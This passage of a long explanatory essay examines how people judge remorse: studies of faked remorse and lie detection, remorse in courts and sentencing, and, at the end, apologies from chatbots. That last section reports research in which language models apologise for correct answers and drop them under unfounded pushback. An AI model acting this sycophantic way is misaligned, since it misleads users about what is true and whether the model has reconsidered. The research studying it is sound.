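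Students who faked remorse showed a wider range of emotions, including anger and contempt, which sincere students did not show. They also tended to jump straight between positive and negative expressions, while sincere students usually returned to a neutral face in between. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the students also hesitated more in their speech when they were faking.

*Cry Me a River* (ten Brinke and Porter, 2012) studied people with far more to lose than these students. The 78 men and women had appealed on television about a missing or murdered relative, and courts later convicted 35 of them of involvement in the relative's death. Fifty-two, half of them guilty, spoke directly to the missing person, the culprit or the public, and the researchers expected lies to be easiest to see in these direct appeals.

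During these direct appeals, 15 of the 26 guilty people raised their eyebrows as if surprised, compared with 5 of the 26 innocent ones. Ten Brinke and Porter think the guilty were trying to look grief-stricken. A grieving person raises only the inner ends of the eyebrows, which is hard to do on purpose. Half of the guilty people also smiled slightly, as did 6 of the innocent. The guilty used about half as many words as the innocent, and more of those words were tentative ones such as "maybe". But they did not hesitate more, although hesitation had distinguished false remorse in students.

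Someone who is only performing remorse may look sorrier than someone who feels it. In *Sorry, Not Sorry*, Yamamoto, Kimura and Osaka (2021) showed 53 Japanese students a film in which water spills over a café customer, who gets angry. In one version the server was at fault, and in the other the customer's own hand slipped. The students then played the server and apologised to a camera, all in the same words.

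Students who were not at fault, and so were apologising only for the customer's anger, lowered their brows for longer, as people do when they are sad. Those who also rated themselves good at performing in public turned down the corners of their mouths for longer. Students who rated themselves poor performers looked at the camera for less time when their apology was sincere. The effects were small, everyone was role-playing, and the lowered brows might have expressed annoyance with the customer. Still, a teacher who expects a sorry child to meet her eye and look sad might well prefer a performed apology to a sincere one.

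Guilt may show very little when a person is alone. In *The nonverbal expression of guilt in healthy adults*, Stewart, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) filmed 77 adults as they watched videos meant to make them feel guilt, disgust, pride or another emotion. Before each video, the participants read a statement presented as a finding about them, such as "You waste much more food than average". When they felt guilty, they bowed their heads less than during any other emotion and turned away less than during several others.

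Stewart and colleagues suggest that people may need an audience before they show guilt, or that guilt may have no clear outward sign. Videos about the viewers' own failings may also have just held their attention. Guilt about food waste is also very different from remorse towards a crying boy, so Nora might show hers more visibly. But if people do need an audience, a bowed head is partly a message to others, even when the guilt is real.

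Some people look away or show little feeling for reasons unrelated to remorse, such as a mental health or developmental condition. In *Atypical behaviours found in some mental health conditions negatively affect judgments*, Lim, Young and Brewer (2022) had 392 people watch videos of actors to test the effect of behaviours including averted eyes and a flat expression. Observers tend to read unusual behaviour as deceit.

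### From a group difference to one person

A real difference between two groups can be almost useless for judging one person. For example, a detective who suspected everyone who smiled slightly during a direct appeal would have been right about 33 of the 52 people (the 13 guilty ones who smiled and the 20 innocent ones who did not). He would have been wrong about the other 19, clearing 13 guilty people and suspecting 6 grieving relatives.

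A smile would be a less reliable sign of faking where fewer people fake. Suppose 100 people apologise, 20 of them falsely, and they smile at the same rates as the people on television. About 10 of the false apologisers and about 18 of the sincere ones would smile, so most of the people who smiled would be sincere.

Combining several signs should work better. When ten Brinke and Porter put the raised eyebrows, the smile, the number of words and the share of tentative words into one formula, it classified 90% of the 52 people correctly. But they had chosen those four signs for distinguishing these same people, and they tested the formula on them too. Such a formula picks up chance patterns in the sample along with real differences, so it will usually do worse on new people. Ten Brinke and Porter call for tests on larger and different samples.

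They also report that a day's training raised a group of psychologists' accuracy from 46% to 81%. The trainers taught them the signs found in these pleas, then tested them on videos of the same pleaders. Testing them on videos of new people would better show what they had learned.

Larger reviews have found little that reliably reveals a lie. *Deceptively simple* describes an analysis of 158 possible signs of lying. A few, such as the pitch of the voice, were associated with lying on average, but they varied so much from person to person, and within the same person, that they were almost useless for detecting a lie. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (2020) concludes that decades of work have not produced a single reliable non-verbal sign.

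The same review finds no scientific support for the popular idea that microexpressions, facial expressions that last a fraction of a second, reveal when someone is lying. They were rare in the televised appeals, and innocent people showed them about as often as guilty people did.

### How often observers are right

Few experiments have tested how well people judge remorse itself, but some have tested whether they can recognise false tears. Van Roeyen, Riem and colleagues (2020), in *The Damaging Effects of Perceived Crocodile Tears for a Crier's Image*, showed 202 people eight silent clips, each two to seven seconds long, of adults crying. Four of the adults were actors. The observers were right 57% of the time. They recognised 62% of the real tears as real, but only 52% of the acted tears as acted. The test was hard because the clips were short and an actor who thinks of something sad may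 shed real tears.

The observers thought much worse of people whose tears they took to be fake. On a scale up to 100, they rated the reliability of people they believed at 55 on average, and that of people they disbelieved at 27. They may have distrusted certain faces from the start and called the tears fake for that reason. Whether the tears were real made very little difference to the ratings. The people who were really crying averaged 43 and the actors 41.

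Observers also disagree about the same apology. *Sincerity Is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a study in which 126 people imagined being the victims of a violent burglary and rated the sincerity of a filmed apology by an actor. Their ratings varied widely, with an average of 3.8 out of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.4.

Observers also don't seem to know when they are wrong. In *Will get fooled again*, Baker, ten Brinke and Porter (2012) showed 116 people 20 televised appeals for missing people, half of them made by someone responsible for the disappearance. According to the British Psychological Society, the participants were overconfident, especially those who scored high on emotionality, one part of emotional intelligence. Feeling sympathy for someone who looks upset does not help an observer tell why they are upset. Michael White, a Canadian who had murdered his pregnant wife, made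 a tearful appeal for her return that convinced even her mother.

People may be even less suspicious when nobody has asked them to look for fakes. PsyPost's *Physical displays of remorse make public apologies seem more genuine* reports experiments in which researchers digitally added or removed tears in photographs of public apologies, or made the apologisers seem to kneel. Participants judged those who cried or knelt more genuine, and the researchers found no sign of cynicism. Van Roeyen's observers called 45% of the clips fake, but they were asked about it after every clip.

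Lie detection has been studied far more than the detection of remorse. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 observers, without training or equipment, judged short statements by strangers. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% usually expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) reports the same average and little variation in accuracy between settings.

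Almost none of this small advantage came from what people saw. They were right about 50.5% of the time with video alone and about 54% with video and sound. They did better with a written transcript than with silent video. This makes a child's apology hard to judge, because Nora and Ida use the same word and the observer has little to go on except their faces.

In Bond and DePaulo's data, people talking to the speaker believed more of what they heard than onlookers did, but were no more accurate. Speakers with a strong reason to want to be believed looked less honest on video, which could count against a child who is anxious to make things right. People in many countries also expect liars to fidget and avoid eye contact out of shame. Adults may expect the same of a child who feels guilty, so one teacher could take Nora's lowered eyes as remorse and another as a sign that she is pretending.

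Experience does not seem to help people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which experts, such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, heard the same statements as other people, and the experts did no better. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later analysis in which the best individuals scored about 75%, no higher than the best scores expected from guessing. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* reports that the reliability of individual scores was only 0.13, where 1 is perfect consistency, so someone who does well on one set of statements will probably not stand out on the next.

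Bond and DePaulo think the ability to detect lies is real, and note that it is larger than most effects in social psychology when measured against the differences between observers. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection* replies that this is the same result on a different scale. An average accuracy of 54% across thousands of people is very unlikely to be luck, but an observer who achieves it is still wrong 46 times in 100. The article responds to researchers such as ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), who suggest that people may detect lies better unconsciously than when asked directly, and argues that any comparison between the two must use the same measure for both.

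Knowing a child may make a parent only slightly better at judging whether the child is sincere. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which observers already knew the speaker, but they included experiments that tested whether having seen the speaker before made a difference. It raised accuracy from 52% to 56%, and observers also tended to give a familiar speaker the benefit of the doubt. Bond and DePaulo say that even long-term acquaintances score within a few points of 50%.

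A parent may still do better than this by considering the circumstances, as ten-year-olds do when they know that nobody was watching. She might compare occasions and notice that Ida never says sorry to a child whose mother has gone home, which she couldn't learn from a single look at Ida's face.

### What a verdict of "sincere" is worth

Suppose 1,000 children apologise and 800 of them mean it. An observer judges each child and is right 54% of the time, whether the child is sincere or not. The figure of 800 is invented, and the 54% comes from research on lies, although van Roeyen's 57% for tears is close.

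| | Observer says "sincere" | Observer says "insincere" |
|---|---|---|
| 800 children who mean it | 432 | 368 |
| 200 children who do not | 92 | 108 |
| Share of these children who mean it | 82% | 77% |

The observer calls 524 children sincere, and 432 of them are, which is about 82%. That is only slightly higher than the 80% of all the children who are sincere. Bond and DePaulo's separate figures for truths and lies also give 82%. Whatever share of the children is sincere, this observer's judgment that a child is sincere raises the probability by at most about four percentage points.

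A verdict of "insincere" is more dangerous. The observer would call 476 children insincere, but 368 of them are sorry, so a teacher who acted on the verdict would be wrong about three times out of four. Given how observers treated people whose tears they thought were fake, these children could undeservedly lose a good deal of trust. The observer would have to judge more than 80% of the children correctly for a verdict of "insincere" to be right more often than wrong. Even if the formula for the televised appeals worked as well on new people and on apologies, about a quarter of the children it classified as insincere would be sincere.

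The observer would make fewer mistakes by calling every child sincere, since that would be right 80% of the time. But the observer would then never catch Ida, so the better policy depends on whether it is worse to miss performed remorse or to doubt a sincere child.

If five teachers each had a 54% chance of being right and their mistakes were independent, their agreement that a child was sincere would raise the probability of sincerity from 80% to about 90%. But teachers who watch the same tears will tend to make the same mistake, so their agreement adds much less evidence than five independent judgments would.

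### Why observers stay poor and performers improve

People usually get better at a judgment when they soon find out whether they were right. They often do not find out soon whether someone lied because, as ten Brinke and colleagues point out, catching a liar tends to take time and requires either objective evidence or information from someone else. Remorse is harder to check than a lie. If a boy denies eating a biscuit, his mother may find the crumbs, but no similar evidence will show that Ida did not care about Sam.

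People get little feedback on these judgments, and what they get can mislead them. If a teacher believes Ida, the teacher closes the matter and never learns whether that was right. If the teacher doubts Nora and keeps pressing her, Nora may burst into tears. The teacher may then conclude that the pressure made Nora sorry, when she had been sorry all along.

Rewatching a recording of the apology might not help either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Rewatching Videos of People Shifts How We Judge Them, Study Indicates* describes research by Kristin Donnelly and colleagues, who found that spontaneous behaviour looks more rehearsed when people see it again. A teacher who replayed Nora's apology might become more suspicious of it without judging it any more accurately.

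A child performing remorse gets much better feedback than the adult judging it. When Ida says "sorry", she sees whether the teacher turns away or goes on scolding, and she can speak more quietly or hang her head the next time. She can also prepare what she says. In 15 experiments that varied how long speakers had to plan, Bond and DePaulo found that observers were slightly worse at judging prepared statements and slightly more inclined to believe them.

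Adults learn to perform remorse in the same way when a lot depends on it. *Professional regulation and attitudinal issues* describes how tribunals expect doctors accused of misconduct to show "genuine insight" into what went wrong. The signs they look for have become so routine that a doctor can prepare a "redemption script". But doctors also have to avoid appearing to follow a formula. One cast doubt on his sincerity by seeming to treat the process as a "box-ticking exercise". A doctor who is truly sorry but badly prepared could therefore do worse than a well-coached colleague.

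## Judging remorse in court, and whether it predicts conduct

An offender awaiting sentence has even more reason to look sorry than a doctor facing a tribunal. In most common-law countries, judges can give a shorter sentence to someone who shows remorse, and in an American capital trial, the jury's view of the defendant's remorse may determine whether he is sentenced to death.

### Where remorse can change the outcome

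Rocksheng Zhong, a psychiatry lecturer at Yale, told MEL Magazine that the practice of judging remorse in court goes back to early British common law and owes more to tradition than to statutes. The US federal sentencing guidelines come close to mentioning remorse in only one place, a section on "acceptance of responsibility". The guidelines give each crime an offence level, which judges combine with the defendant's criminal record to find a recommended sentence range in months. A defendant who clearly accepts responsibility gets two levels off. In more serious cases, prosecutors can ask for a third if he gave notice of a guilty plea early enough to spare them from preparing for trial.

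In the guidelines' long-standing table, a drop from level 20 to level 17 lowers the sentencing range for someone with little or no criminal record from 33–41 months to 24–30. Defendants who go to trial seldom qualify for the reduction. A well-advised defendant who feels no remorse can therefore get all three levels by pleading early, while one who needs several months to face what he did may lose the third. Early pleas save money and spare witnesses from testifying, which are good reasons for the government to reward them whether or not the defendant is sorry.

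Before many American sentencing hearings, a probation officer interviews the defendant and recommends a sentence. *The Double-Edged Sword of Remorse and Emotions* (Greberman and Berryessa, 2025) reviews interviews with 151 such officers. One considered remorse more important than a person's background. The officers expected remorseful people to need less supervision, which would lighten their own caseloads.

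Parole boards may ask about remorse again years later. Bronnimann (2020), in *Remorse in Parole Hearings*, calls it "an elusive concept with concrete consequences". Remorse can also affect whether an American court transfers a young person accused of a serious crime from juvenile court, which traditionally aims at rehabilitation, to adult court. Duncan (2002), in *So Young and So Untender*, explains that judges have assumed a contrite child will respond to treatment and a remorseless one will not.

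Showing remorse is also risky, because an apology can amount to a confession. Greberman and Berryessa warn that a defendant who apologizes may lose his appeal as a result. A lawyer may therefore tell a remorseful client to keep quiet.

### How the reward weakens the evidence

Suppose 100 guilty defendants come to court and 50 are remorseful. If an apology earned them nothing, perhaps 40 of the remorseful ones would apologise, along with 5 of the others. A judge could then be fairly confident that an apology was sincere, since 40 of the 45 (89%) would be.

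Now suppose an apology takes a year off the sentence. Most of the remorseful defendants were going to apologise anyway, so the number who do rises only to 48, but 40 of the remorseless defendants now apologise too. The judge hears 88 apologies, and only 55% are sincere. These figures are invented, but a reward will lower the share of sincere apologies whenever it persuades many more remorseless people than remorseful ones to apologise.

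The reward also changes who stays silent. Suppose we add five innocent people who were convicted and refuse to apologise. They make up 5 of the 60 silent defendants (8%) without the reward, and 5 of 17 (29%) with it. A judge who treats silence as a sign of callousness would then be much more likely to be misjudging an innocent person.

Greberman and Berryessa also interviewed 61 American state judges. Many were extremely sceptical of emotional displays, and some feared that defendants cried "crocodile tears" to get a shorter sentence. Yet judges said they look for remorse at sentencing and find it useful in deciding how strongly to intervene.

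The judges said that remorse seldom shortens a sentence drastically, and that they should not punish people too heavily for lacking it. Some states forbid judges to explicitly treat a lack of remorse as a reason for a harsher sentence. This rule protects innocent defendants less than it seems to, because if nearly everyone apologises and gets a year off, a defendant who cannot honestly apologise serves a year longer than normal.

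### What jurors and judges look for

Eisenberg, Garvey and Wells (1998) interviewed people who had served on capital juries in South Carolina and found that those who believed the defendant was sorry tended to favour life imprisonment. In similar interviews in California, 69% of the jurors who had voted for death mentioned lack of remorse as a reason. Jurors may partly have been justifying a decision they had already made, but experiments also suggest that displays of emotion matter. In *Defendant Remorse and Publicity in Capital Trials* (2015), people who watched a simulated sentencing hearing were less likely to choose death when the defendant appeared emotional.

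Most capital defendants do not testify, so jurors have to form their impressions by watching them sit in silence. In the California research, jurors considered only 2 of 37 defendants remorseful, and in both cases they relied on something other than the defendant's behavior at trial. Karla Faye Tucker, on trial for murder in Texas, tried to follow her lawyer's advice to look dignified and calm, and people called her cold. When she smiled at her father, the press reported that she had smiled at someone else. After that she stopped looking out into the courtroom.

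*Defendant Remorse, Need for Affect, and Juror Sentencing Decisions* tested physical signs of remorse on mock jurors, including slouching, a red face, a sad manner and crying. The participants read about these signs instead of seeing them, so they didn't face the difficult part of judging remorse in court, which is deciding whether a particular flushed face means remorse or embarrassment.

Judges interpret the same behaviour differently. The table below sorts some answers from interviews with 23 criminal judges in Connecticut. An Alford plea, in the fifth row, is a guilty plea in which the defendant does not admit the crime but concedes that the prosecution would probably win.

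| What the judge observes | Favourable or neutral interpretation | Unfavourable interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant hangs his head | He is showing respect | He has no remorse |
| He looks the judge in the eye | He is respectful | He is disrespectful |
| He says nothing | He is shy, frightened or mentally ill | He is remorseless or not interested |
| His behaviour suddenly improves | Medication, counselling or coming off drugs has helped him | He is putting on an act |
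| He enters an Alford plea | His lawyer chose a tactic, which says nothing about remorse | He is saving face and thinking only of himself |
| He writes a letter of apology | It may comfort the victim | It may intimidate the victim |

The Connecticut judges also disagreed about whether anyone can judge remorse well. Some said that decades of experience had made it easy to spot a fake, while one thought it was the height of arrogance for a judge to believe this. Research on lie detection, in which experts did no better than other people, favours the second view. So does disagreement among judges, because when two of them draw opposite conclusions from one defendant's lowered head, at least one is wrong.

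The study included 23 judges from one state, some of whom recommended others as participants, so it can't show how common each opinion is. Their answers do reveal how little guidance judges have. The judges agreed that remorse should make no difference to sentences for murder and rape, but capital jurors have described it as one of their main considerations in murder cases.

### Remorse that courts miss

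In March 1989 Cameron Kocher, a nine-year-old in Pennsylvania, took his father's hunting rifle, pointed it out of an upstairs window towards some children on snowmobiles, and shot seven-year-old Jessica Carr. A few minutes later she lay dying in a neighbour's living room. As Kocher passed her on his way to play Nintendo, he told another child, "If you don't think about it, you won't be sad."

The trial court refused to transfer Cameron to juvenile court and counted his apparent lack of remorse against him. The state's Supreme Court overturned the decision for a different reason, but one judge dissented, stressing that Cameron had gone back to his game as if nothing were wrong. Cameron later pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter and received probation until he was 21.

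Duncan thinks the courts misunderstood the remark, because a boy who explains how to avoid being sad may have something to be sad about. Children put painful facts out of their minds more readily than adults do, and they cannot stay sad for as long. They also may not understand what they have done. Fully understanding death includes knowing that everyone dies, that nobody comes back, and that a dead body can no longer do anything it once did. Most children probably do not understand all three before about age ten.

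Older children can seem just as cold. Gina Grant killed her mother in 1990, at 14, and within hours joked to a police officer that she had no body parts in her pocket. Duncan argues that teenagers often hold back tears for fear of seeming like small children again. She recalls that she went to class in a bright pink top the morning after her father's suicide and did not cry over his death for a year.

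These cases show that a child's apparent indifference is ambiguous, but not that either child felt remorse. Duncan examines seven cases closely and compares them with nearly 200 published ones that mention remorse, but no one can know what a nine-year-old felt in 1989. The argument is strongest on timing, because a court that draws conclusions from a child's first few minutes after a killing is looking at shock and confusion as well as character.

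Medication can also flatten a person's expression. In *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992), a US Supreme Court case about a man who had to take antipsychotic drugs during his trial, Justice Anthony Kennedy warned in a separate opinion that such drugs could prevent a defendant from showing remorse. Most of the Connecticut judges said they would make allowances for mental illness. But they tended to treat it as something a person either has or lacks, whatever the condition, so someone without a diagnosis might get no allowance. Probation officers told Berryessa they worried about how to judge unusual expressions of remorse, and some were more suspicious of defendants with a psychiatric diagnosis.

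Autistic defendants may face a similar problem, because they may not use their eyes, face and voice as a judge expects. Two sources are relevant, though both are weak evidence about real trials. The experiment by Lim, Young and Brewer gives some reason for concern, but it used actors. 1Cademy's *Presentations of remorse*, a brief note for students, mentions a study suggesting that autistic people may be at a disadvantage because of how others perceive their remorse, and says that educating the public might help.

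Judgments of remorse also differ by race and culture. In one American capital case, white jurors described a Black defendant as cold and deceptive, while Black jurors thought he was sincere and remorseful. Some defendants come from communities where looking a judge in the eye is rude, or where showing remorse looks weak.

Berryessa uses "remorse bias" to describe how officials dismiss real remorse as fake because of their assumptions about who can feel remorse and how they should show it. The probation officers tended to doubt defendants with traits they associated with violence, including gang membership, a long criminal record, drug use and being male. Some female officers said they had trouble empathising with men. Rutgers School of Criminal Justice's *New Research Examines “Remorse Bias” in Legal Decision-Making* (2026) describes a newer study of judges, in which Berryessa and Greberman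 propose that similar habits of thought may especially harm defendants who already face criminal stereotypes.

A long record can reasonably count as evidence that an apology is insincere, since a man who has apologised for five burglaries and then committed a sixth has given people reason to doubt him. But his record already lengthens his sentence under most guidelines, so officials who also use it to deny him the reduction for remorse count it against him twice. Interviews about how officials think cannot show how many remorseful people they misjudge, because researchers have no independent way to find out who was sorry.

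### Assessing a lack of remorse in young people

Some children seem to feel unusually little guilt. Psychologists describe them as having callous-unemotional traits. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, includes these traits in its entry on conduct disorder, a diagnosis for young people who persistently violate rules or other people's rights. The manual lists four signs: a lack of remorse or guilt, a lack of empathy, indifference to doing badly at school or in other important activities, and shallow emotions. A clinician needs to find at least two, lasting at least a year and appearing in more than one relationship or setting.

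That standard requires much more evidence than a remark beside a games console. The manual also rules out counting remorse that a young person expresses only after getting caught or when facing punishment. The diagnosis therefore includes the distinction between Nora and Ida, but a clinician who meets a child for an hour in an office cannot observe it. Clinicians rely instead on people who know the child, and on questionnaires such as the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits. It has 24 statements, some about guilt and concern for others, with versions for parents, teachers and the young people themselves.

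Each of these people has a limited view. Ida's teacher sees her apologise but not how she behaves when no teacher is present, and so might rate her as more remorseful than shy Nora. Parents see far more, including how a child treats a younger brother when she thinks nobody is listening, but they have a stake in the answer. A parent who fears a diagnosis may remember the one tearful apology that a parent worn out by years of fighting may forget. Teenagers know best whether they lie awake over something they did, but they may deny it to look tough, or claim it if they realise that a judge might see their answers.

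Averaging the ratings would not solve this if all the adults had seen the same performance. Clinicians can learn more by asking about particular episodes, such as a time when the child owned up to something nobody would have discovered. But a lack of examples may only mean that a remorseful child put things right without telling anyone.

### Whether remorse predicts reform

Judges value remorse mostly because they think it makes a person less likely to offend again. This is plausible, but there is little reliable evidence that the remorse people show in court has this effect. Duncan doubts that a lack of remorse before age 18 reliably predicts later crime. She also suggests that the most agonising kind of remorse may prevent people from making a fresh start, if they come to condemn themselves instead of what they did.

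The closest evidence concerns guilt-proneness, a person's general tendency to feel guilty after doing wrong. Psychologists usually measure it by describing everyday situations and asking people how likely they would be to react in various ways. Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014) studied 476 inmates of an American jail and found that those more prone to guilt were less likely to offend again in their first year after release.

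Shame-proneness did not predict reoffending overall, apparently because it had two opposing effects. Inmates prone to shame tended to blame other people for what they had done, and blaming others was associated with more reoffending. Once the researchers controlled for this blame, shame-proneness was associated with less reoffending. It would therefore be too simple to treat guilt as helpful and shame as harmful.

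Research on people outside jail has found something similar about guilt. According to *The relationship between impulsivity and shame and guilt proneness*, aggression and substance use are more common among people who are prone to shame, but not among those prone to guilt. *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another* offers the explanation that people feel guilty about specific things they can control, such as not trying hard enough, and ashamed of things that seem permanent. People can change their behavior more easily than their character.

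*Shame and Guilt-Proneness in Adolescents* likewise links guilt to less delinquency and more concern for others, but adds that guilt can become harmful when it merges with shame or when a person has no way to make amends. Prison blocks many of the usual ways to make amends, so a prison sentence could turn useful guilt into harmful guilt.

The jail study found that guilt-prone inmates reoffend less often, but this doesn't support the idea that defendants who appear to feel guilty in court will also reoffend less often. The study used a questionnaire to measure a lasting tendency, while a judge sees one emotion about one crime, from a person who may gain months of freedom by showing it. Inmates can also give flattering answers to a questionnaire, but they have much less to gain.

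A judge would also have to tell guilt from shame, which may be hard even in a long private conversation. For *I'm Not That Person*, researchers interviewed forensic psychiatric patients about their offences. They first treated guilt, shame and regret as separate themes, but had to combine them because the patients' accounts overlapped so much. One patient felt "terrible about having done that", which could describe any of the three.

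Researchers could test the judges' assumption by having trained observers rate defendants' remorse at sentencing and then following those defendants after release. The observers would have to keep their ratings from the judge. Otherwise people who seemed remorseful would get shorter sentences or more help, which might be why they later stayed out of trouble. Researchers would also need to control for age and criminal record. If the ratings still didn't predict conduct after release, judges would lose their main practical reason for rewarding displays of remorse.

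### Apologies that help the victim

Even then, judges might want to hear offenders apologise. In Greberman and Berryessa's interviews, some said an apology can give a victim a sense of closure and make her less afraid that the offender will hurt her again. The lack of one can also be painful. In one hit-and-run case, a lawyer discouraged the driver from apologising while the victim was in a coma, because it might damage her defence. Eight months later she said she was sorry for what had happened but did not admit her part in it, which frustrated the victim's family.

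A public apology can do some good even if nobody knows whether the offender means it. When he says in open court that he did it and that it was wrong, he gives up his denials, and the victim no longer has to defend her account. This fits Helmreich's view that an apology is more than an expression of feeling. But if the apology makes the victim feel safer because she believes the offender has changed, and he has not, it has misled her about a danger.

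Meeting each other may give victims and offenders more than a brief statement in court can. *The Psychological Impact of Participation in Victim-Offender Mediation on Offenders* used a questionnaire before and after mediation, with items such as "I feel guilty" and "I feel regret", and reports evidence that offenders' guilt and empathy for victims increased. If these meetings can lead to remorse, judges who assess it at sentencing may be doing so too early.

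One clear benefit of rewarding apologies is that more victims receive one. In the example of 100 guilty defendants, assuming one victim each, 88 victims would hear an apology if apologizing shortened the sentence, and 45 if it did not. A court could instead invite the offender to speak to the victim after the judge has fixed the sentence. Only 45 victims would then hear an apology, but 40 of those apologies would be sincere, provided the offenders were not already hoping to impress the parole board.

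## What an apology from a language model shows

A chatbot's training has rewarded it for saying the right thing to people who are displeased. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous amount of human writing. People in that writing often apologise after a complaint, so the model becomes likely to do the same. Then people compare the model's replies, and developers adjust it to produce more of the kind that gets good ratings. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that such assistants favour agreeable replies over accurate ones, partly because of biases in the ratings.

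Like the teacher who praised every apology she heard, a rater who sees a single conversation can judge how graceful an apology is but not whether the model makes the same mistake with another user the next day. Such ratings therefore can't be used to favour a model that improves over one that only sounds as if it will.

### Apologies for correct answers

Alnasser and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the capital of the UK. The model says London, the user says this is completely false, and the model apologises and changes its answer to Edinburgh. To test how models respond to such challenges, the researchers put 2,310 scenarios to each of 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. They used templates for the objections, regardless of whether the model's answer was right. On the factual questions, about 96% of the first answers were correct.

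The models apologised in 33% of their replies. They kept their original claim in 59% of the replies with an apology, 68% of those without one, and 65% overall, so an apology should hardly affect a user's estimate of whether the model has dropped the claim. They apologised in 23% of replies to mild objections and 42% of replies to strong ones, although "That's completely false" contains no more evidence than "I don't think that's quite right". This resembles Ida's response to the teacher's glance more than Nora's response to the fallen tower.

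Some of these apologies may be harmless, since "Sorry for the confusion" can simply express sympathy. But Alnasser and colleagues warn that users may take an apology to mean the model has corrected its answer, when the model has not reconsidered it.

Models abandoned a claim in anywhere from 0.8% of replies, for GPT-5.2, to 40%, for a small DeepSeek model. Replies like the Edinburgh one, which substitute a different claim, made up only 1.5% of the total. These figures include replies to requests for advice and explanations, which have no single correct answer. They also depend on an AI judge, which agreed with a human expert 97% of the time about whether a reply contained an apology, but only 71% about what had happened to the claim.

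A model that gives up its answer may also be right to do so. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measures the effect of pushback separately for right and wrong first answers. Pushback led the models to commit to a wrong answer 42% to 43% of the time when they had first answered correctly, but led them to the right answer only 13% to 14% of the time when they had first answered wrongly. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that this imbalance shrinks in larger models and disappears at about seven to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Models of that size are small by current standards, so the imbalance may not affect the chatbots most people use.

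Leading models change their answers in different ways. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven of them by replaying conversations with and without the user's objection, since a model may change its answer just because someone asks again. On arithmetic problems, one model redid the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without writing out any working. A user who saw only "You're right, I apologise" could not tell the two apart.

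### Whether the words are an apology at all

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) mainly argue that chatbots are not the kind of thing that can apologise. They argue that even a chatbot's most sophisticated output is "at most a rote apology", like the recorded apology played to callers on hold. Such output falls far short of Nick Smith's categorical apology, as do most human apologies.

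Part of this argument is that to apologise, a speaker must have an attitude towards something she herself did. A chatbot writes "I" because the word is common in human writing, but repeating first-person sentences does not give anyone first-person attitudes. If a friend says "I am angry", we conclude that the friend is angry, not that we are. Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers think language models have something like beliefs, but reply that a system could have beliefs about the world but none about itself as a wrongdoer.

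They also argue that chatbots lack moral agency. A person who accepts an apology assumes that the offender can decide to act differently in future. Many chatbots retain nothing after a conversation ends, and if a chatbot does better next time, it is not because of a decision it expressed in its apology. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even if the complaint has no basis. In 2024, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer it had given on another day had cost him $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, although it had only the user's word for this.

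On Helmreich's account even a company can apologise sincerely, so a chatbot's lack of feeling would not by itself make its apology insincere. If he is right, the argument from agency matters more than the absence of sorrow, and its strength depends partly on how developers build chatbots. They could build one that records its mistake, checks for it in later conversations and warns users where it remains unreliable. Magnus and colleagues would say that such a system still hadn't taken responsibility, but users could at least learn something from its apology about what it would do next.

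Alternatively, the company may be the one apologising. In Goffman's terms, a chatbot both animates and composes the apology, which leaves open who the principal is. When a recording apologises to callers on hold, the principal is presumably the bank, which knows they are waiting and could hire more staff. A chatbot's developer can likewise change the model, but nobody at the company knows about a particular mistake or has decided to apologise for it, so the company is at best a distant principal.

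Some philosophers suggest that users can pretend a chatbot's statements are assertions, because this helps them learn about the world. Magnus and colleagues doubt that the same pretence works for apologies, because users who pretend that a chatbot is sorry learn only about an imaginary chatbot. They accept that an apology could be informative if the chatbot apologised more for graver mistakes and declined to apologise when it had made none. The models that Alnasser and colleagues tested often apologised for correct answers, so they did badly by that standard.

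### Which apologies people prefer

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz also co-wrote *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment on how people respond to these apologies. The researchers showed 162 people conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot gets the time of a reservation wrong. In another, it invents an academic reference. In the third, it suggests nursing or teaching to Alice, who likes problem solving and teamwork, and she asks if it would have said the same to a boy.

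For each mistake, participants chose between two apologies at a time. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory one also explained how the mistake happened, and the empathic one described how the mistake might have affected Alice.

Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall, and about half of those who chose one said they appreciated the explanation. When the chatbot had given biased career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, partly because blaming the training data sounded like an excuse. They had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a reference. People who thought chatbots had less agency were more likely to choose empathic apologies, so a person can like the sympathetic wording without believing the chatbot feels any sympathy.

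The experiment could not show whether the chatbot would reform, because every apology was followed by the same successful correction and each conversation ended with Alice satisfied. The chatbot's explanation for the invented reference is a reason to expect that it would make the mistake again. It says that it generates replies from patterns in its training data without checking them, and then immediately offers Alice another reference. The new reference is real, but nothing in the apology suggests that the chatbot has checked it.

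Apologies may also keep people using a chatbot. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that ChatGPT's apologies were the strongest positive predictor of whether students stayed engaged. This is a correlation, and students who work with ChatGPT for longer also have more chances to catch its mistakes and prompt an apology. Like the routine emails to dissatisfied customers in Nottingham, a chatbot's apology might satisfy people without changing what happens next. If developers train models on what users like, they may get more pleasing apologies but no fewer mistakes.

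### What models do after apologising

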